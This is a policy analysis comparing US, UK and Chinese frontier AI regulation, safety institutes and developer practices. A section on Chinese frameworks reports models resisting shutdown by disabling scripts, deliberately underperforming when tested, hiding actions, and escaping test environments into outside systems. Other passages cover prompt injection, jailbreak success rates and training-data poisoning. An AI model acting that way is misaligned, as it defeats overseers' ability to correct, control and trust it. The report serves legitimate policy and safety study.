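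Burnham became prime minister in July and has talked about AI risk far more than his predecessor, but he hasn't proposed a frontier AI law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement on safeguards first and dedicated domestic legislation afterwards. In October Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)), but no law specific to frontier AI requires them to comply.

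The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to an AI safety law now before Parliament. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government is considering whether the bill and the wider rules should also cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses.

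The bill would help a hospital survive an attack by an AI agent. But it is mainly about the organisations that might be attacked, and it wouldn't require a developer to test the agent before releasing it.

A House of Commons committee wants much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps. For example, the government has no legal right to see a model, no power to stop its release, and no way to make a developer report incidents. The committee also found too little protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 already gives frontier developers firmer duties on incident reporting and whistleblowers than British law does.

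Britain could regulate foreign developers that offer their models in the country, as the European Union does through its AI Act, though a company would find it easier to stay out of the British market than the much larger European one. This option weakens one possible defence of the government's caution, which is that a British law would have few leading developers to regulate. The committee itself says that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, and Google DeepMind's American parent could presumably move work out of London.

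### Access depends on Washington

AISI relies on the goodwill of companies and, as it learned in 2026, of the White House. As written, the June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's two best models covered Britons as well as Chinese users, and British customers lost access until Anthropic restored the models. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

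In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) includes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

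The administration dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October. The same day, the British government said that AISI was testing the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

The interruption was short, but it shows how one kind of safety effort can get in the way of another. American officials reasonably wanted time to protect American systems, but the way they did it kept out an experienced outside tester that might have found problems the Americans had missed. China isn't part of the stated reason, so this is at best weak evidence about the effect of rivalry.

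Washington was not the only obstacle. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month, which it could do because the arrangement is voluntary.

AISI may have more reliable access to Chinese models than to American ones. Once Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, the institute can download and test it without asking permission. By then, the institute can warn people about the model's dangers, but it is too late to prevent the release.

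### Influence by persuasion

Britain has little power over developers, so it tries to shape what other governments believe and agree to. The International AI Safety Report is probably its most ambitious attempt. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the report as a shared summary of the science, modelled partly on the UN's climate reports. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel.

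The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the safeguards work. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for rival governments to support. Even so, TIME reported that the United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second.

Other countries have copied the institute itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries, often set up with British help. They think AISI could mediate technical disputes impartially because it belongs to neither AI superpower. In October Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

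Britain has been less consistent about signing declarations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign an agreement on safe and trustworthy AI. Startups Magazine attributed the refusal to concerns about national security and global governance. Britain was also not among the first signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* listed the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The declaration remained open to others.

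The absence probably doesn't mean Britain opposed the idea. Burnham joined a call on AI chaired by President Emmanuel Macron the same day and thanked him for his work on international cooperation (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026). He may have been saving his effort for a plan of his own.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He has proposed four principles:

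- people can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it

Burnham told the committee that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 is a more useful forum for this than the Paris Call because both the United States and China belong to it. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the compact.

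The fourth principle could cause particular trouble. Burnham said developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", which is very hard to reconcile with publishing their weights, as many Chinese companies do.

### Is Britain in a race?

British ministers sometimes talk about AI as a contest. Narayan said in October that the country could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The same funding package included an extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and money for chip design in Edinburgh. But £60 million is too little to catch OpenAI or DeepSeek, and is roughly what the four largest American spenders planned to invest every hour in 2026. The policy makes more sense as an attempt to attract investment and rely less on foreign technology.

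Safety and security also got more of the money than growth did. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the whole package at more than £700 million. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) found £621 million in itemised funding, about two-thirds of it for four security programmes: £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber defence programmes and £120 million for AISI.

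These figures show that Britain puts defence against misuse first in practice. Burnham's speeches are about keeping humans in control, but most of the security money will go on spotting outbreaks, developing medical countermeasures and finding weaknesses in computer systems. Only AISI's share, about a fifth of the itemised total, pays directly for testing and research on frontier models. The emphasis on cyber defence is understandable. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and he suspected that AI had helped with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

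Growth and safety are also less opposed in Britain than in the American debate. Checking other people's AI systems is a British industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite government figures of 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and a hope of reaching almost £20 billion a year by 2030. Stricter rules, at home or abroad, would bring these firms more customers.

If US-China rivalry has weakened British policy, it is probably because Britain wants to stay close to Washington. The delayed bill and the refusal to sign in Paris both date from early 2025, when the Trump administration was most hostile to AI regulation. Britain also has reasons to stay on good terms with American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised its new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. AISI also needs both companies to keep sharing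 their models voluntarily, so ministers have a practical reason to avoid a fight with them over legislation.

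## What does the Chinese government mean by AI safety, and how do the three governments differ?

Of the three national governments, only China's requires companies to test an AI model and report the results to a regulator before offering it to the public. China is the strictest of the three on what a chatbot may say about politics, but the required tests have had little to do with loss of control or weapons. Chinese officials have written about those dangers more and more since 2024, though few of their warnings have so far become requirements for companies.

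### One word for safety and security

English separates safety, which is mostly about accidents, from security, which is about people who mean harm. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, so translators have to decide how to translate it. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, gave its 2024 rules for testing chatbots an English title beginning "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University called them *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) because most of the text was about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. ChinAI's translation, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, uses both words.

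*Anquan* also has a political sense. Hellström writes in *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese official language, that "national security" and "state security" are the same phrase in Chinese. Officials use it for protecting the Communist Party's rule against domestic or foreign threats, and it covers culture and social stability as well as the army. So an official who says AI must be *anquan* may mean it shouldn't give a patient the wrong dose, or that it shouldn't help anyone attack the Party.

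"Controllable", another common term in Chinese AI policy, is also ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a July 2026 collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

This makes it easy to overestimate how much Chinese and Western officials agree. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the Chinese state puts political control first and that companies have to follow. The title of a Chinese document on "AI safety" is therefore a poorer guide to its contents than which dangers it lists, in what order, and what a company has to do about each one.

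### What a company must do before release

The government introduced its rules in stages. The first, in force since March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and shopping apps. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In August 2023, the Interim Measures extended this duty to chatbots and image generators and added a required safety assessment.

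TC260's 2024 standard explains how to do the assessment. The developer first checks its training data, and may not use any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks the model's answers for 31 listed risks, and separately tests whether the model refuses the questions it should. The developer submits a report on these checks when it files the model with the regulator. A company that builds its service on someone else's model must choose one already on file. After launch, the company must keep monitoring the answers and retrain the model when it finds problems.

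A newer version of the standard, in force since November 2025, requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. China Media Project found that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list of risks. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Other risks on the list, such as bias and leaks of personal information, would be familiar to a Western regulator.

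China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Z.ai gave stock answers about the government's good work and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also praised official efforts. One question to three models is weak evidence, but the answers are consistent with what the test questions reward.

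The 2024 standard did mention other dangers. One sentence told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But the required assessment covered only training data, answers and refusals, so a company could pass it without testing for any of these dangers. When TC260 began turning the document into a national standard, it left that sentence out of the first draft.

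The filing duty also applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a new model inside the company without filing it. This hardly matters for political content, because the public never sees the answers, but it matters much more for loss of control. No Chinese rule requires the testing before internal use that the draft SAFE AI Act would require.

Later rules supplement the filing system. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. In October 2025, China's legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but it gives companies no specific new duties. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI interpreted the clause as a sign of continuing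 attention from policymakers.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's more recent plans are vaguer, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who led the drafting of one of the unofficial proposals, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. He concedes that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a general law.

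### Agents and the courts

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, forced officials to consider risks beyond content. In early 2026 an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the official reaction. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in February, and in March the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's mascot, and it drew over a million views on one social network.

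In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents in general. The agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over its decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They also named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The guidelines carry less legal weight than the 2023 measures, but they are the closest China has come to telling companies what to do about an AI system that acts against its users' wishes.

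The Supreme People's Court followed in September with 24 articles on how judges should handle AI disputes. In its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court acknowledged that China had no dedicated AI law and told judges to apply existing ones. Much of the guidance covers cloned faces and voices, unfair pricing and false information. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), a company can be liable if it doesn't act in time after a person reports that its AI has produced content violating their rights.

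For software, a victim must show both harm and fault by the company. But Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, cites official commentary that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. The standard for robots is harsher. According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the judges who reviewed the draft wanted to restrain developers' urge for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. Such liability could reward real safety effort, but only for harms that leave somebody able to sue.

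### How loss of control entered official documents

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024, under the CAC's guidance. In it, TC260 wrote that it couldn't rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version adds that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so, and includes "preventing loss of control" as one of its principles.

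By September 2026 they had less need to speculate. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The framework credits industry reports, and the last example closely resembles what American companies had disclosed over the summer. If that is where it came from, American openness about accidents has helped inform Chinese policy.

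The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The authors think AI already shows signs of this and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control. They propose working towards shared international norms on catastrophic risks.

The framework is guidance, however, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. It also calls promoting AI innovation the "first task". It lists export controls by "certain countries" that cut off chips, software and services among the dangers to the supply chain. American officials adopted those controls for national security, and Chinese officials count them as a threat to *anquan*.

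Standards and testing bodies have moved more slowly than the framework. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because CAICT judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher because they were already happening. CAICT still recommended monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. It also observed that foreign tests focused more on frontier risks, while Chinese tests focused on domestic laws, policies and values.

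That ranking was defensible in 2025, but it looks less so after the American incidents of summer 2026. CAICT had already begun to change course in February 2026, when it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark, the set of tests it runs on Chinese models. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new categories, and Concordia AI couldn't tell when CAICT would run the rest.

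CAICT has done more on hacking. For the November report, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium risk. A government-backed body thus published unflattering results about some of China's best-known developers, on a danger unrelated to censorship.

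In March 2026, TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Lab, which has its own framework for frontier risks. At the first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A few days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year, which were more ordinary: agents, data protection, AI companions that imitate people, and ways of grading applications by risk. A standard for agents could well cover loss of control, but no item on the list is specifically about loss of control or weapons.

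### What the leaders have said

Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, gave the subject its biggest political boost in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". His premier, Li Qiang, had made much the same point there a year earlier, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. But Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi himself had spoken of loss of control over AI specifically. In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave AI's risks a prominent place in the speech. In earlier speeches, leaders had usually left safety to the end or mentioned it briefly with other matters.

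It is less clear what Xi meant. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in the way international researchers are. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal gave "human control" a broader meaning, which included preserving human judgement and power.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was more specific in September. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he named six main risks, including one to the country's political regime. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) quotes him on "hostile forces" that use AI to spread political rumours cheaply, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned about foreign spies collecting data and AI that finds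 weaknesses in computer systems, and he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to critical infrastructure.

Most of these worries are about China's enemies using AI. An American official could raise much of the same list about China. Chen wants faster legislation and a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. Either could eventually help with loss of control, but he wants them mainly to protect the state.

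### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

China's counterpart to the American and British institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese experts later took part in the Bletchley summit and joined an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which helped make the subject respectable in China. Once Britain and the United States had their institutes, the Chinese experts wanted a body through which to talk to them. They launched CnAISDA in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit.

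CnAISDA's leading figures are well connected and include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, and it uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Because it is a network, the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. Its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which puts development before safety, while the English name reverses the order.

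CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it doesn't test models itself, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Several of its members run tests, some for content that the government dislikes and some for dangers such as help with making toxic chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the tests' quality hard to judge. They think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions. They expect the association to have its main effect through its members, who now have more influence at home.

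No single Chinese institution does what AISI does. A British official who wants to compare test results has to work out whether to contact CnAISDA, CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger diplomatic project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The government proposed it in July 2025 and launched it a year later at the Shanghai conference, with headquarters in the city. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology.

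The offer has attractions for the many governments that can't afford the best American models and had little say in writing the rules that Western countries now recommend. Chinese open-weight models are free, and Washington can't cut off access to them as it did to Anthropic's in June. Xi also said in Shanghai that AI should not undermine "the diversity of world civilizations", and a government plan published around the time of the conference mentions providing scientific resources to the Global South.

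There are also good reasons for doubt. Schaefer points out that China's earlier attempts to create technology governance bodies haven't been very successful, and she is waiting to see whether a broad range of countries join. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, questions whether Beijing would respect diversity that conflicted with its politics. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models.

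Whether WAICO will do more than spread AI matters for safety. TC260's 2026 framework gives WAICO a central place in international cooperation on AI safety. But the benefits China advertises are mostly access and development, and a body that wants many members quickly has little reason to start by asking them to accept strict tests.

### Serious or for show?

Sceptics can point to the gap between what officials say and what companies must test. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports another suspicion, that Beijing will use talks on AI safety as cover for complaints about export controls. This suspicion has some support, since both TC260 and Chen list foreign technology restrictions among the problems of AI security. Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at the only round of AI talks between American and Chinese officials under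 Biden, held in Geneva in 2024.

Interest within the Chinese industry also seems limited. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese practitioners were still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, filing and content rules after Anthropic announced Mythos. Some Chinese experts asked why Americans lead the conversation on AI safety when the United States has no basic federal framework. The question is fair, but it doesn't address how well Chinese tests find dangerous behaviour.

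But the evidence suggests that not all of this is for foreigners. The government put loss of control into guidelines for Chinese agent developers and had CAICT test Chinese coding models for hacking, neither of which it would need to do to impress diplomats. The timing can also be explained without deception. Lu argues that Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models were far behind the frontier, and paid more attention as the models got closer. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

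I think the government's motive matters less than the debate about it suggests. If it makes developers test for loss of control because it wants to look responsible, they will still have run the tests. It is also better placed than Washington to require them, because companies already have to file their models and the CAC could add dangerous capabilities to the assessment without a new law. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. So far, though, the binding rules are mostly about content, and the measures on frontier risks are mostly voluntary.

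### The three governments compared

All three governments worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and in 2026 all three began to talk more about loss of control. They differ more in what they can make a company do than in what worries them. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks ranked first** | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and rivals getting American technology | Cyberattacks and biological misuse in spending; loss of control in speeches | Political security and harmful content, then cyberattacks and data leaks; loss of control is rising |
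| **Legal force** | No federal frontier safety law; binding state laws and export controls | No frontier safety law | Binding rules for public AI services; frontier risk framework is voluntary |
| **Who tests** | Developers, and CAISI by agreement; outside auditors to follow | Developers, and AISI by agreement | Developers or assessors they hire, for filing; CAICT and research labs test some frontier risks |
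| **Before release** | No federal duty to test; voluntary government access for up to 30 days; some states require a published safety framework | No legal duty | Safety assessment and filing with the CAC for services to the public in mainland China |
| **Stated view of competition** | A race that America must win, mainly against China | A reason to rely less on foreign technology; wants international rules | A "strategic battleground" among major powers; opposes technology barriers and rejects American calls to slow down |

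## How do American, British and Chinese developers' safety practices compare?

No national rules require tests for hacking, weapons or loss of control, so frontier developers largely decide for themselves how careful to be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more about their safety work than the leading Chinese developers, and their models usually resist harmful requests better. But American companies vary greatly, and the weakest does worse than some Chinese companies.

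### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff gathered evidence from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average across the six areas.

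The risk assessment area covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests. The current harms area covers models' results on standard safety tests, the strength of their safeguards, and the harm they have already done. The existential safety area covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The other areas are safety frameworks, governance (including whistleblower protection) and information sharing.

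| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
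| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The best and worst American companies are two points apart, about twice the difference between the American and Chinese averages, counting Google DeepMind as British. Mistral, a French company, came last although the European Union has stricter AI rules than the United States. Letter grades can exaggerate small differences, though. xAI scored just below the 0.7 needed for a D-, so it isn't much worse than Z.ai or Alibaba.

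xAI earned its F in several ways. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and the company had published nothing on how well its models can do AI research. They also cited reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children and digitally undressed people, including minors. Meta did better overall, and it now pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But it got a D- for current harms, partly because of its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding.

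The Index doesn't grade Moonshot. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so it misses GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and most of what came out over the summer about American AI agents breaking into other people's systems.

### Does the Index favour Western companies?

To some extent it probably does. Three of the six areas, which make up half of the overall score, depend mainly on what a company has published. Western developers are used to regulating themselves in public, whereas Chinese developers report to a regulator in filings that outsiders don't see. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Five of the nine did, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. Another indicator, which measures a company's opinions more than how careful it is, is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

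The Future of Life Institute gave the experts an explanation of Chinese laws and standards, as it did for the previous edition, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions. The experts seem to have used it, because the institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the rules they operate under rather than their own initiative.

Dropping the three areas that depend most on publication is one way to check how much the bias matters. The remaining letter grades average about 1.8 to 2.1 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 0.7 for Meta, 0.6 for Z.ai and Alibaba, and 0.2 for DeepSeek and xAI. The three leaders keep their advantage over the Chinese companies, but Meta and xAI do not have much of one.

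The gap almost closes on current harms, the area that depends least on paperwork. Z.ai and Alibaba are one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and well above Meta and xAI. These scores may overstate the Chinese companies' relative safety, since American companies lost marks over lawsuits and press investigations that a Chinese chatbot would be less likely to attract. Reviewers also warned that passing the standard safety tests shows little more than basic competence.

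All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. China's filing system does little to excuse this, because it doesn't require tests for dangerous abilities. A company might still run such tests privately, but neither the institute nor any other outsider could tell.

### What companies publish, and who checks it

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes companies from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counted at least twelve developers with frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a framework.

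Having a framework doesn't guarantee much. Anthropic's is the most detailed, with defined risk levels, a named officer in charge and outside reviews. OpenAI's lets the company's leaders overrule its safety advisers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but found that its framework did not specify what would happen if a model crossed one, and the reviewers made the same criticism half a year later. Several American companies have also weakened earlier promises to pause.

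The difference in published test results is larger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe how they test for dangerous abilities, including how they try to draw out a model's full abilities. Reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks and Anthropic was strong on loss of control, with good tests for scheming and for models doing AI research on their own. Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2, but CAISI noted that the company reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Alibaba is more open than its Chinese peers about how often its models misbehave.

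Outside checks are weak everywhere. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm, which is probably the most direct evidence about misuse. No company had run one for the flagship models in the Index. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, and it admitted that the tests finished after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing this late can protect the public but does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

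In China, the government-backed CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT has usually published the results without naming the companies, as Concordia AI notes. Customers therefore can't use the results to choose a safer model, though developers can still learn from them.

Google DeepMind is the closest to a British developer, and its safety record seems much like those of its American rivals. It has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Reviewers also praised its watermarking of AI-generated content, which lets software recognise it. They were less satisfied with its governance because they couldn't establish which internal body, if any, can stop a release without senior executives' agreement, and they found no formal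 audit. British law has no requirement that would fill these gaps, so there is little reason to expect a London headquarters to make a difference.

### Chinese frameworks and promises

China does have a detailed framework for frontier risks, but it comes from a research institute. The Shanghai AI Lab wrote it in 2025 with Concordia AI. It covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
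- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that carries out AI research without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For these dangers, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at the level of risk it treats as intolerable. A developer can release a model in the green zone, below both lines, with ordinary monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over its release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The framework follows what the lab calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph.

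The lab has used the framework to test leading models, all of which fell in the green or yellow zones in the first round. The lab later found that bad examples making up as little as 1% to 5% of training data could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas.

The red line is a firmer commitment to stop than most leading American developers now make. But the Shanghai AI Lab isn't one of the leading companies, and none of the three Chinese companies in the Index has published a similar framework.

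Those companies have made voluntary promises instead. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a body attached to CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that these closely mirrored the promises developers from around the world had made in Seoul earlier that year. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a second set of commitments from the alliance, on the safety of AI agents.

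It is hard to tell whether they have kept these promises. The main promise in Seoul was to develop a framework for severe risks. Eighteen months after signing the Chinese version, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published one. They may have private ones. Alibaba, for example, divides safety work between the team that trains its Qwen models and a separate security team. But outsiders can't hold a company to a framework they haven't seen, and one Index reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

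The evidence on agents isn't encouraging either. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to Concordia AI. CAICT didn't name the agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies behind them had signed the commitments.

### How well do the models resist harmful requests?

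Testers can compare models directly, without relying on what companies publish. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals. The American models complied with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

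This result warrants caution, partly because the American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to declare that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so it didn't test any extra filters in DeepSeek's online service. The result is therefore most relevant to businesses that download the model. Open weights probably don't fully explain the gap, since one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight.

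Private researchers found much the same about DeepSeek. In early 2025 the American company Cisco tested several models with 50 harmful requests, according to SecurityWeek. DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of them, and OpenAI's o1 failed to block 26%. The other models' failure rates ranged from 36% to 96%, so at least one of DeepSeek's competitors did almost as badly.

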